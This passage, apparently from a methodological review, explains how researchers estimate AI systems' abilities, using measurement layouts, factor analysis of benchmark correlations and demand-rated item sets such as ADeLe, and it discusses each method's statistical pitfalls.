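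The agent with a planted weakness in memory is the closest match to the example of 0.5 and 0.9. The analysts identified its poor memory, but they also estimated its object permanence at 28, while the other agents with a single weakness mostly got 48 or more. Although they had included the right dependency in the layout, they still attributed some of the failures to object permanence. The formula suggests this happened because a longer time out of sight raises the demands on both abilities. The layout's estimate was wrong, yet its standard deviation was only 0.4, which indicated almost no uncertainty.

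The two "fraudster" agents, which went to where they had last seen the reward, completely misled the analysts. This strategy works in nearly all the tasks but fails in some adapted from experiments with day-old chicks, where the lights go out and the reward changes course in the dark. Only 36 of the 2,188 tasks were hidden-reward tasks of this type. One of these agents passed 99% of all tasks, and the layout gave it the same estimated object permanence as the agent that passed everything. Burden and colleagues suggest giving the chick tasks more weight when an agent does well on the others. That would help, but only an evaluator who already suspected this strategy would know which tasks to weight.

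### Checking the analyst's judgement

The main objection to measurement layouts is that the analyst decides where the arrows go. Burden and colleagues acknowledge that the method's biggest difficulty is that it requires detailed knowledge of the tasks. The arrow from memory to object permanence seems safe for an animal that has to remember where the reward is. An AI agent that receives its last thousand camera images at every step may hardly need memory in that sense. The researchers model only what a task requires, to avoid treating AI systems like people, but their view of what it requires can still assume a human way of doing the task.

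A language model can make mistakes when asked which skills depend on which others. *CurLL* (2025), a framework for studying how language models learn skills in stages, used a language model to predict which skills are prerequisites for others and to rate each link from 1 to 5. Later stages had more prerequisites, as expected, but some of the links were wrong, including one from an English skill in stage 2 to a science skill in stage 1.

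Leaving out an arrow between two abilities is also a judgement about whether one depends on the other. Prunty and colleagues use a layout with no arrows between its eight abilities. When they profiled six language models, object permanence had the lowest average level, at 0.29, compared with 5.59 for factual knowledge. If following an object through a written story requires a model to keep track of earlier sentences, the low level may partly reflect weakness in that ability rather than in object permanence.

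The usual check is to predict results that were not used to fit the layout. Burden and colleagues compared the layout's predictions with a baseline that used only each agent's average pass rate. The layout had the better Brier score for 21 of the 30 invented agents, an equal score for 4 and a worse one for 5. For the agent that failed at lava, the layout scored 0.067 and the baseline 0.250. These are good results, but the baseline is a single number per agent. The layout was not compared with one that lacked the arrow, so the predictions support the layout as a whole more than any one part of it.

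A layout can predict results almost perfectly even when its explanation is wrong. One invented agent could find hidden rewards only in tasks where the reward was under one of three cups. The layout did not include the type of task, so the analysts concluded that the agent had weak object permanence and trouble with platforms. The layout's Brier score for this agent was 0.012, one of the best in the study, compared with 0.250 for the average pass rate. The mistaken explanation predicted well because the cup tasks were the only hidden-reward tasks without platforms. It would have failed on a cup task with a platform, but the battery had no such task.

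Good tests of an arrow use combinations of demands for which rival explanations predict different results. In the formula for object permanence, a reward hidden for 4 seconds in the only possible hiding place makes the same demand on object permanence as one hidden for half a second in one of eight places, but the demands on memory are 4 and 0.5. An agent with a memory level of 2 would have memory performances of 0.12 and 0.82 on these two items. An agent weak only in object permanence would do about equally well on both.

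Another check is to compare the layout with a prediction program that receives the same demands but does not model abilities. Tešić and colleagues did this for the Melting Pot contest, using a linear regression and two more flexible machine-learning models. Their layout multiplied seven abilities, with no arrows between them. Much better predictions from the flexible models would have suggested a missing arrow or a wrong formula, but both approaches did better than predicting the average score for most entries and did poorly for several. Tešić and colleagues suggest that the listed demands left out something important in those several cases. They interpreted ability profiles only for entries where the layout explained more than a quarter of the variation in scores, which is a sensible precaution for other evaluators too.

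Simulations are a weaker check when the same formulas generate and analyse the results. Prunty and colleagues used the same layout to simulate the answers of 20 invented agents and to estimate the agents' abilities from those answers. The estimated strengths and weaknesses correlated at 0.92 with the true ones, which shows that the method works if its formulas are right. Burden and colleagues' blind test was harder to pass because the designers did not use the analysts' formulas to build their agents.

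### Learning the arrows from data

Jin and colleagues tried to infer the dependencies between abilities from test results instead of specifying them by hand. They used the Open LLM Leaderboard, which lists the scores of thousands of language models on six benchmarks. Most of these models were made by fine-tuning, or further training, one of a few base models. A strong base model raises many scores at once, which could make unrelated abilities look connected, so the researchers analysed the models built from each base model separately.

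The researchers assumed that a few underlying abilities produce the benchmark scores in the same way for every base model, but that how strongly one ability affects another can vary between base models. This variation helps reveal the order of the abilities. For four base models from the Llama and Qwen families, the best fit was a chain in which general problem-solving affects instruction following, which in turn affects advanced mathematics. The data don't fully determine what the abilities are, because a version in which a later ability is mixed with earlier ones fits equally well. The researchers chose among the equivalent versions by matching each ability to the benchmark it resembled most.

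The result also depends on which base models the analysis includes. When Jin and colleagues added two smaller ones, the arrow from instruction-following to mathematics remained, but the link from general problem-solving to instruction-following was less stable.

The researchers tested the more stable arrow, from instruction-following to mathematics, by training models on a small set of instruction-following examples. The mathematics score of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.23 to 0.28. Llama-3-8B improved far more at following instructions, from 0.12 to 0.50, but its mathematics score stayed at 0.05. This difference fits the weaker arrow they had estimated for the Llama model, though Llama-3-8B may also have known too little mathematics for better instruction-following to help.

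Jin and colleagues add that higher mathematics scores may partly reflect better instruction-following, since a model has to interpret the problem correctly and give its answer in the right format. To the extent that formatting explains the gain, better instruction-following raises the mathematics score without improving mathematical ability. That part of the gain would disappear if a person marked the answers and ignored their format.

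## What correlations between benchmark scores say about independence

Jin and colleagues looked for a chain of abilities behind six benchmark scores. Most studies of such scores have a simpler aim, which is to estimate how many separate abilities the scores reflect. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, and many studies have found a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the differences between systems across many tests. These correlations support the conclusion that the abilities of AI systems are not independent, in the sense that high levels tend to go together across systems. They don't show that one ability needs another, or that one can make up for another.

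### From a correlation table to a factor

Suppose many models take four benchmarks, two in mathematics and two in reading damaged print, and their scores correlate as follows:

| | Maths 1 | Maths 2 | Print 1 | Print 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Maths 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Print 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Print 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

The first component in a principal component analysis is the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. Here, with all scores on a common scale, it is the plain sum of the four. Because every row of this table has the same total, 1 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 3.0, that total is the component's eigenvalue, the amount of variance it captures. The scores have a total variance of 4, one for each benchmark, so the first component accounts for 75%. The second component is the maths scores minus the print scores.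 Its eigenvalue is 1 + 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.6, or 15% of the variance. The last two account for 5% each.

Factor analysis starts from an assumption about how the scores arise:

$$x = Lf + e$$

Here x is a model's list of scores and f is its levels on a few hidden factors. The loadings L measure how strongly each factor affects each benchmark, and the error term e is whatever affects only one benchmark. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that principal component analysis has no error term, so the quirks of a single benchmark, such as an unusual answer format, end up in the components.

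Factor analysis divides up only the variance that the benchmarks share. If that is 80% of each benchmark's variance, the shared total is 3.2, and the first factor accounts for 2.8 of it, or 87.5%. The same table gives a first component of 75%, so percentages from the two methods aren't directly comparable.

Two correlated abilities would also explain this table exactly, as well as one large general factor and a small contrast do. Suppose each benchmark measures only one of the two abilities, noise makes up 20% of the variance in its scores, and the abilities correlate at 0.75 across models. The scores will then correlate at 0.8 within each pair and at 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 between pairs.

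The usual rules for counting factors would miss the second ability. Kaiser's rule keeps components with an eigenvalue above 1. Parallel analysis keeps components whose eigenvalues are larger than those from random data of the same shape, and for the second of four components that threshold is about 1. The second eigenvalue here is 0.6, so both rules would keep only one factor.

### What the studies found

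The first such study of language models, by Ryan Burnell and colleagues in 2023, covered 29 models and 27 tasks. It found three factors, which the researchers called language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. According to Kearns, comprehension correlated at 0.43 and 0.51 with the other two, and at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. With so few models, the fit was worse than social scientists normally accept.

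Later that year David Ilić reported a single general factor. In 2024 he and Gilles Gignac published a fuller version, which used 591 models and 12 tests. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, but they also needed a narrower factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge to get an acceptable fit.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines 39 benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the index. The first component explained about half the variance, with positive weights of similar size on the main benchmarks. The second explained barely more variance than it would in random data. Models that scored high on it did relatively well on computer-use and other agent tasks, and relatively poorly on video understanding,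 visual puzzles and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The analysis estimated many missing scores from the nearest neighbours in the data, which probably makes the models look more consistent than they are.

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If the categories matched unrelated abilities, the correlation between categories should be near zero. Epoch AI gives the number of benchmarks as both 17 and 15, and some pairs of benchmarks may have had only five models in common.

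*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, March 2026) reported that one factor accounted for 75% of the total variance in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor. The researchers also gave up to ten models picture puzzles that require completing a pattern. Scores on these puzzles hardly correlated with the average of the standard benchmarks (0.09), but with so few models the true correlation could easily be above 0.6.

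Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected 42% of the possible scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks. For the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. On four of these benchmarks, it accounted for 92% among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% among four released from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer tentatively interprets the fall as a sign that models began to specialise when reasoning models arrived. But random scores for four models on four benchmarks would give a first component of around 60%, so the fall is very weak evidence.

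Krakauer also reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult knowledge questions. This may be weak evidence that the two abilities are independent, because the analysis required only five models per pair. If there were only five, a true correlation as high as 0.89 would be compatible with the result. The paper also gives inconsistent counts. It reports 28 positive correlations among six benchmarks, but six benchmarks form only 15 pairs, and it would take eight to form 28.

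Negative correlations that appear after removing the general factor also need care, because the removal itself can produce them. When Krakauer subtracted the first component from the five core benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations became negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as specialisation beneath the general factor. But subtracting what five benchmarks have in common leaves remainders that sum to nearly zero, which forces their average correlation to about −1/4, whether or not improving one ability weakens another.

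Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested whether economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use, measure something separate. The data, from a July 2026 leaderboard, covered 96 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance across all 12 benchmarks, only four of which were economic. Under a rule Zhu had set in advance, the economic benchmarks did not form their own factor. The second eigenvalue was 0.91, and with so few configurations it needed to exceed 1.57. A second ability like the one in the table of four benchmarks would also have failed this test.

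### Six structures for one leaderboard

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures using answers to individual items from over 4,000 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The misfit column below measures how far each structure's predicted correlations were from the real ones. The last column shows how well each structure predicted held-out answers, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

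| Structure | Misfit (RMSEA) | Prediction (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated abilities, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor only | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| General factor that acts through six abilities | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Six correlated abilities | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| General factor plus six unrelated specific ones (bifactor) | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| The same, with correlated specific factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

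Hardy and colleagues prefer the bifactor structure, which combines low misfit with good prediction. They reject both six unrelated abilities and a single factor. The evidence against six unrelated abilities comes from the correlations, because that structure predicted the held-back answers just as well. This isn't surprising, since each model had already answered other items from the same benchmark.

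The more flexible structures still fitted well when the researchers assigned items to benchmarks at random, so a good fit doesn't show that the factors match the abilities named on the benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues also warn that 4,000 entries contain much less independent information than 4,000 unrelated models would, because so many of the entries derive from a few base models.

### Release date and model size

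Two abilities can correlate strongly because both improve over time. If each correlates at 0.8 with release date and they have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, close to Epoch AI's median correlation for benchmarks in different categories. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a strong trend over time, with a rank correlation of 0.88 between estimated capability and release date across 757 models.

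The range of model release dates also affects these correlations. Epoch AI notes that one of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Another benchmark covers only models released since December 2024, which leaves more room for rankings to differ between tests.

Removing the trend weakens the general factor but doesn't eliminate it. In Krakauer's core set, the first component fell from 90% of the variance to 77%. In Zhu's three-factor analysis, the first factor fell from 74.5% of the shared variance to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this 14.9-point drop is wide, running from a rise of 5.3 points to a drop of 32.7.

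Model size has a similar effect. Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles and language tasks. Controlling for size lowered the average rank correlation between subtasks from 0.64 to 0.48 and made a few of the correlations slightly negative. One factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. Models' scores on it rose with their size, and Kearns argues that it was mostly a proxy for size.

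His own results complicate that argument. His preferred analysis includes model size and rescales the scores to allow for guessing and for the S-shaped curve. It yields three factors, with shares of 41%, 36% and 14%, in place of the dominant one. But the same rescaling without model size gave 41%, 37% and 14%, so the rescaling seems to have broken up the dominant factor, not the control for size. A similar transformation had the opposite effect on Zhu's data, raising the first factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%, so these percentages depend heavily on how the analyst prepares the scores.

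Controlling for date or size can also remove too much. If a single improvement in training made newer models better at everything, controlling for date would remove its effect along with any coincidental correlation. Zhu therefore describes the part that follows the date as containing real progress. Any remaining correlation may have other common causes, such as better training data or a richer developer.

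Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one separately. Epoch AI regards the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

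Even the sign of a correlation between two benchmarks can depend on which models are included, so the correlation is not a fixed property of the abilities they test. *BenchScope* (2026) compares MATH, a set of competition problems, with MuSR, which tests reasoning about short stories. Across 4,576 models, the two correlated at about +0.5. Among the 3,502 models of known size, the correlation was +0.32 after controlling for size. In a selected group of 188 models, the correlation was negative, and it remained negative, at −0.625, after the same control.

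### Benchmarks that overlap

The choice of benchmarks can create a large factor too. *Benchmark^2* (2026) found that two sets of olympiad mathematics problems, OlympiadBench and OmniMath, ranked models almost identically, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.99. Suppose an analyst uses three mathematics benchmarks that correlate at 0.9 with each other and one print-reading benchmark that correlates with none of them. The first component will account for 70% of the variance even though the two abilities are unrelated. The analyst could tell they are unrelated from print reading's loading of zero on that component, but not from the percentage alone.

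One factor can dominate a narrow set of tests even when no two of the tests are duplicates. *AGC-Bench* (2026) measures creativity in six domains, and one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance among 83 models, a larger share than Haznitrama and colleagues found for general benchmarks.

Most benchmarks also draw on several abilities. Suppose A, B and C are uncorrelated abilities, and three benchmarks depend equally on A and B, on B and C, and on A and C. Each pair of benchmarks shares one ability out of two, so their scores correlate at 0.5 and the first principal component captures 67% of the variance, even though the abilities themselves are uncorrelated. As Krakauer notes, Godfrey Thomson raised this kind of objection to general intelligence in people in 1916.

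Benchmarks can also share an answer format. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety, and grouped the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured. Model rankings on the capability benchmarks often correlated as strongly between groups, such as reasoning and knowledge, as within them. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format or task structure correlated more strongly than benchmarks with the same stated purpose. The accuracy score of BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

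This result could mean that the abilities themselves, reasoning and knowledge, rise together across models, or only that the benchmarks don't measure them separately. Correlations between scores can't distinguish these explanations.

### Abilities that leave no trace

Factor analysis can only find abilities in which the systems differ. This is the main objection of the ADeLe Team, which developed the demand scales of Zhou and colleagues. If nearly every model of a generation has an ability, or nearly every model lacks it, it explains no differences between them and does not appear as a factor. For example, every model on a text leaderboard can parse a simple English sentence and must do so to pass the items, but no factor for parsing will emerge. Similarly, if every model in a study scored zero for storing new memories, as GPT-5 did in the assessment by Hendrycks and colleagues, factor analysis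 would not reveal the gap.

The ADeLe Team adds that populations of AI systems change far faster than human ones, and that the usual benchmarks cover too little. It cites the conflicting factor counts as a symptom: Burnell found three, Ilić one and Epoch AI two. Counting two for Epoch AI is generous, since it called its second component borderline. The counts also differ because studies use different rules for deciding how many factors to keep. Zhu mentions another study that used a looser rule and found eight factors in 60 models and 44 benchmarks, and Kearns found five using parallel analysis on a much larger sample.

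The team also finds it inconsistent to credit language models with only one to three abilities while calling them jagged, meaning very good at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others. This objection is weaker, because all models could be jagged in the same way. If every model had the same large gap between factual knowledge and object permanence that Prunty and colleagues found on average, the differences between models would still fit on a single dimension. An evaluator who saw only the general factor would not know the gap existed.

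The ADeLe Team prefers to define abilities in advance and rate how much of each a benchmark item requires, so it doesn't have to infer the abilities from differences between models.

### The case for a single index

A single index score is enough for some purposes, such as putting models on a common scale when most have scores on only a few benchmarks. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.90 between its index and the individual benchmarks, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96. Some agreement is inevitable because the index is calculated from those same benchmarks.

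In a harder test, Zhu predicted each of the four economic benchmarks from the other eleven benchmarks in his set. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance in the target scores, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors had a small but consistent advantage under the linear methods that predicted best, but the average did better under methods based on decision trees. Someone comparing a model from 2024 with one from 2026 would lose little by using the average, but there is more reason to look at separate scores when choosing between two models released in the same month, because the progress over time that dominates the average hardly separates them.

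An index can also be misleading about which models are best. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by their general factor instead of the leaderboard's total, about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. Their results also suggest that training can move specific abilities in opposite directions, which would not be obvious from a total. Instruction tuning was associated with a much higher specific factor for instruction-following and a lower one for reasoning about stories.

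The ADeLe Team objects that the index's scale depends on which models and benchmarks are in it, and both change every few months. It also considers a single dimension insufficient to explain or predict success on particular tasks. An extension of the index from late summer 2026 uses four dimensions: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agent tasks, and older question-answering tests. The four dimensions predicted left-out scores much better than a single dimension did. But only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs produced different sets of dimensions until the analysts added assumptions about which systems should be better. The benchmarks that best define the fourth dimension had no results for models released after mid-2024, so it may partly reflect when people stopped using those tests.

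### What a general factor cannot settle

A general factor describes how ability levels vary across systems, so it cannot show whether a strength offsets a weakness within a task. Suppose reading and contract language correlate at 0.75 across models, like the two abilities in the table of four benchmarks. Because each ability is tested separately, the correlation would be the same whether the contract reader's chance of success on clause 22 followed the additive rule or the product rule. Finding several factors wouldn't show which rule applies, because uncorrelated abilities can also combine under either one.

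The mathematics of factor analysis can make it look as if the question already has an answer. In the formula x = Lf + e, the factors add up, so a high level on one can always offset a low level on another. Hardy and colleagues' preferred structure does the same inside the logistic curve:

$$P = \sigma(a_0 g + a_k s_k - b)$$

Here g is the general factor, s is the specific factor for benchmark k, b is the item's difficulty, and the a's are weights. This formula is the additive rule applied to factors instead of named abilities. A surplus of g makes up for a shortfall in s because the analysts chose a formula that adds them. The four-dimensional version of Epoch's index also adds its dimensions. Its builders tried multiplying them too, but the fitting procedure did not converge, which reflects the sparse data more than how the abilities combine.

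A strong general factor makes it harder to test whether one ability can offset another. If models that are good at one thing are nearly always good at another, few of them will have a large surplus in one ability and a large shortfall in the other, which is the combination for which the additive and product rules predict different results.

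## Building a test set that can separate the abilities

Evaluators can't choose how abilities go together across models, but they can choose the items. If a test has enough items that are high on one demand and low on another, it can separate two abilities even in a single system. Building such a test takes seven steps:

1. Name the abilities.
2. Write a scale of demand levels for each one.
3. Rate every item on every scale.
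4. Check that independent raters agree.
5. Look for demands that rise together across the items.
6. Add items that are high on one demand and low on the other.
7. Simulate systems with known abilities, and check that the analysis recovers those abilities before testing real systems.

Zhou and colleagues did much of this for ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a set of 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks that they presented in *Nature* in April 2026. Prunty and colleagues followed the same approach for a battery of 19,535 items from 22 benchmarks and added the simulations.

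### Naming the abilities and writing the scales

Zhou and colleagues treat two abilities as distinct if many tasks could conceivably require a high level of one but not of the other, whether or not the abilities are correlated across people or models. In one well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the solver must say where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might require level 4 of understanding other minds and level 0 of quantitative reasoning. Reading degraded print and knowing contract language are also distinct by this definition. Reading a smudged page of random letters takes only skill with degraded print, while understanding a cleanly typed but tangled indemnity clause takes a lot of knowledge of contract language and hardly any of that skill.

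ADeLe has 18 demand scales. Eleven are for cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five are for areas of knowledge. The other two measure what makes an item harder or easier without changing the ability it tests. Atypicality is how unlikely it is that the model has seen the item before, and volume is how long the item would take a competent person. If one item contains ten easy additions and all ten must be right, a model that gets each one right 95% of the time will pass only about 60% of the time, although the arithmetic is no harder. A separate rating, from 0 to 100, records how hard the answer is to guess. Without these ratings, an evaluator could mistake memorised answers for a strong ability, or occasional slips on long items for a weak one.

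Each scale runs from 0 (not required) to 5 (very high), with a description and three example items for every level. As a rule of thumb, each step up should cut the number of people who could solve the item by a factor of ten, from nearly everyone at level 1 to about one in 10,000 at level 5. This is meant to make steps comparable across scales, but Zhou and colleagues haven't yet calibrated the levels against real people. Studies of compensation need comparable steps because a surplus of 3 in contract language can cancel a shortfall of 2 in reading only if the two units are similar, and a scale with finer steps would make the same surplus look larger.

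An easier approach is to record only whether each item requires an ability. *Beyond Scores* (2026) does this for 35 abilities on three mathematics benchmarks, then fits a multidimensional item response model to the results of 41 language models. But a clean page and a smudged one would both be labeled "yes" for reading, so the labels alone can't show how far a system falls short.

### Rating every item

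Ratings of a benchmark's items are a better guide to what it tests than its name is. Zhou and colleagues found that none of 20 benchmarks had both a wide range of demand levels for the abilities it was supposed to measure and low levels for everything else. MedCalcBench, for instance, is meant to test medical calculation, but its only demand that was both substantial and varied was for attention, because the model has to find the relevant details in a patient's notes. *Benchmark Profiling* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by disabling parts of three models. Most of the ten benchmarks it examined drew on several abilities, and benchmarks with similar labels drew on different mixtures.

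Rating 16,108 items on 18 scales takes 289,944 judgements. People needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 items on one scale, so the whole set would have taken one person roughly 3,000 to 6,000 hours. Zhou and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o instead. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 50 items per scale, with three people rating each item, and met to settle the larger disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting human ratings averaged 0.86 on an index called r_WG, where 1 is perfect and 0.7 is usually considered good. A much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 0.74.

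The index is lenient, though. On a six-level scale, two raters who always differ by exactly one level score about 0.83, even if one rates every item 2 and the other rates every item 3. Constant ratings like these would be useless for separating abilities because they don't show which items demand more.

Prunty and colleagues used a stricter check. They had GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each rate every item on 18 abilities, then calculated the rank correlation between the two models' ratings for each ability. It was 0.81 for understanding other minds, but only 0.09 for attention and self-control, which counted as one ability, and −0.03 for remembering to do what one had planned. They dropped both of these low-scoring abilities. Among the 16 they kept, the lowest correlation was 0.38, which is still modest.

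The two models' ratings were within one level of each other on 79% and 82% of items for the two dropped abilities, compared with 74% for cognitive flexibility, which stayed in. Ratings that cluster around one or two levels will nearly always be close to each other, so an evaluator who checked only for close agreement would have kept two scales that contained almost no information.

Two models can also agree and both be wrong. Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, asked language models to predict the difficulty of items in a large reading and writing test. GPT-4.1 did best, with an agreement of 0.58 with the real difficulty levels, on a scale where 1 is perfect. All the models had trouble recognising hard items, and the more advanced GPT 5.4 tended to rate items as too easy. The models were judging overall difficulty rather than applying a rubric for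 one ability, so demand ratings may well be more accurate. But the same tendency would distort an ability profile. If a rater gives level 3 to items that really demand level 4, a system that fails them will seem less able than it is.

Gemini 3 Flash was also one of the six systems that Prunty and colleagues later profiled. They argue that applying a written rubric is a different task from answering the question, and that the rubrics contain human expertise. Their argument is reasonable, but I would not rely on it for the hardest items, where people should check a sample.

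### Demands that rise together

Suppose each item in a test requires equal levels of reading and knowledge of contract language. The contract reader, with levels (2, 5), would then have the same chance of succeeding on each item as a system with the reverse profile, (5, 2), under both the additive and the product rule. A test made only of such items could not show whether a system reads badly or knows little about contracts, however many items it had.

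Items with unequal demands help separate the abilities. The table shows the contract reader's chance of success for low (1) and high (4) levels of each demand, first under the additive rule and then under the product rule.

| | Contract language 1 | Contract language 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Reading 1** | A control: failures suggest trouble with the format or instructions (0.99; 0.72) | Measures contract language with little interference from reading (0.88; 0.53) |
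| **Reading 4** | Measures reading, and tests whether spare contract knowledge makes up for it (0.88; 0.12) | Tests both at once, with little surplus to offset the shortfall (0.27; 0.09) |

For this system, the cell with hard reading and easy contract language separates the rules best. With 20 such items, the additive rule predicts about 18 passes and the product rule about 2. For a system with the reverse profile, the cell with easy reading and hard contract language would separate them best, so a test meant for many systems needs both cells.

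If the additive rule holds and both abilities count equally, even these four cells can't separate the abilities. Only total ability and total demand matter, so the profiles (2, 5) and (5, 2) give identical results. Adding items that demand only one of the abilities solves this. On a smudged page of random letters that demands level 4 of reading, the contract reader has a 0.12 chance of success and its opposite has a 0.73 chance. These items measure one ability without any assumption about how it combines with the other.

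Existing benchmarks have few items that are high on one demand and low on another, because questions that are hard in one way tend to be hard in others. Prunty and colleagues adjusted their selection to include rare, high demand levels, but a battery can include every level of two demands and still lack such items. To handle this overlap, they merged abilities whose demands rose together, which reduced the 16 abilities to eight. One of the eight, action planning and simulation, combines planning, memory for learned procedures, imagining outcomes and spatial reasoning.

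Merging abilities makes the estimates more stable, but evaluators can then no longer test whether one ability in a group makes up for another. The researchers can't test either of their own examples, because they dropped memory for intentions, which planning might make up for, and grouped together the spatial reasoning and procedural memory from their driving example. An evaluator who wants to study a particular pair should write new items for it instead of merging the two.

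In ADeLe, only two pairs of demands had a correlation above 0.8. Zhou and colleagues chose its items to represent the benchmarks in use, not to keep the correlations low, so someone with a narrower question could probably pick a subset that separates the abilities better.

### Reading an ability off a success curve

To estimate an ability, Zhou and colleagues plot a model's pass rate at each level of the matching demand and fit an S-shaped curve. The ability is essentially the level at which the model passes half the time. Llama-3.1-405B's level for knowledge of natural science was 4.3.

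Other demands could distort the curve, since a model may fail a science question because of the arithmetic. To limit this, Zhou and colleagues use what they call dominant slices. At level 3 of one demand, for example, they keep only items on which no other demand exceeds 3. Removing every item with a second demand would leave almost nothing, whereas this rule left 3,785 of the 16,108 items for the Llama curve.

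An ability estimated this way is less sensitive to the choice of items than an average score is. The Llama model passed 62% of the items used for its curve. Repeating the 699 hardest items 500 times would lower that average below 40%, but the pass rate at each level would stay the same, and so would the estimated ability.

The method limits the other demands without removing them. When we draw the contract reader's curve for contract language, the method keeps two kinds of clause at level 3. Some demand no reading of degraded print, and the system's chance of success on these is 0.88. Others also demand level 3 reading of degraded print, and its chance on these is 0.24 under the product rule and 0.73 under the additive rule. If half the items are of each kind and the product rule holds, the curve passes through 0.56 at level 3, which makes the system's knowledge of contracts look worse than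 it is. The results therefore depend on the combination rule, even though the method doesn't assume one. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates also depend on how demands are correlated in the battery.

Some of the 15 models profiled have uneven abilities, which is useful because a strong general factor makes such models hard to find. Knowledge rose mainly with model size, while models trained to reason step by step did better at logical and quantitative reasoning. Small models that learned from the output of a larger reasoning model therefore tend to combine good reasoning with limited knowledge.

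One of these, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, scored 61.8% on OlymMATH Easy, a set of mathematics problems, and 59.1% on GPQA, a set of science questions that require less reasoning but more scientific knowledge. A lower score on GPQA is expected if surplus reasoning does not fully make up for missing knowledge, but a difference of under three points between two benchmarks is only weak evidence of this.

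### Predicting results on new items

Demand ratings also help predict whether a model will pass an item it has never seen. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of the 15 models. The table gives the predictors' average AUC (0.5 for guessing), which is the chance that a randomly chosen passed item was given a higher probability of passing than a randomly chosen failed item.

| Predictor | New items | New tasks | New benchmarks |
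|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest using the demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Llama model trained on the question text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Random forest using word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Logistic regression using the demand ratings | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Random forest using only atypicality, volume and guessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

A random forest combines many decision trees, and word embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The demand ratings did better than a language model trained on the text for new tasks and benchmarks, where a deployer most needs a prediction, but no better on familiar kinds of items. Once the ratings existed, training took four seconds per model, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the Llama predictor. The last row shows that much of the predictive power doesn't depend on abilities.

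Accurate prediction doesn't show which combination rule is correct. Logistic regression adds up weighted demands, so it is a version of the additive rule. It came within about 0.04 of the random forest, which can represent bottlenecks but also many other patterns, such as a demand that matters only above level 3. The forest's small advantage is therefore weak evidence against the additive rule.

Zhou and colleagues also tried formulas that need no training. They turned each margin into a chance of success and averaged the chances. The ordinary average, which lets high chances offset low ones, had an AUC of 0.741. The geometric mean had an AUC of 0.738, and the product of the chances would have scored the same because it ranks items in the same order. A compromise between the two averages did slightly better, at 0.757.

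These figures are too close to favour either rule. The formulas also treat the chance of guessing as one more number to average. If a question can't be guessed, that number is zero, and so is the geometric mean, however able the model is. The geometric mean's predictions were more accurate for weak models, and the ordinary average's were more accurate for strong ones. This is probably because one formula is too pessimistic overall and the other too optimistic, not because weak and strong models combine abilities differently.

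### Testing the analysis on simulated systems

Nobody knows the true abilities of a real model, so a simulation is the only direct way to check whether a test battery can recover them. Prunty and colleagues simulated 20 invented systems with five values of τ, which sets how much the weakest ability counts. At τ = 0, the margins are averaged. The table shows the correlation between true and estimated levels for each ability.

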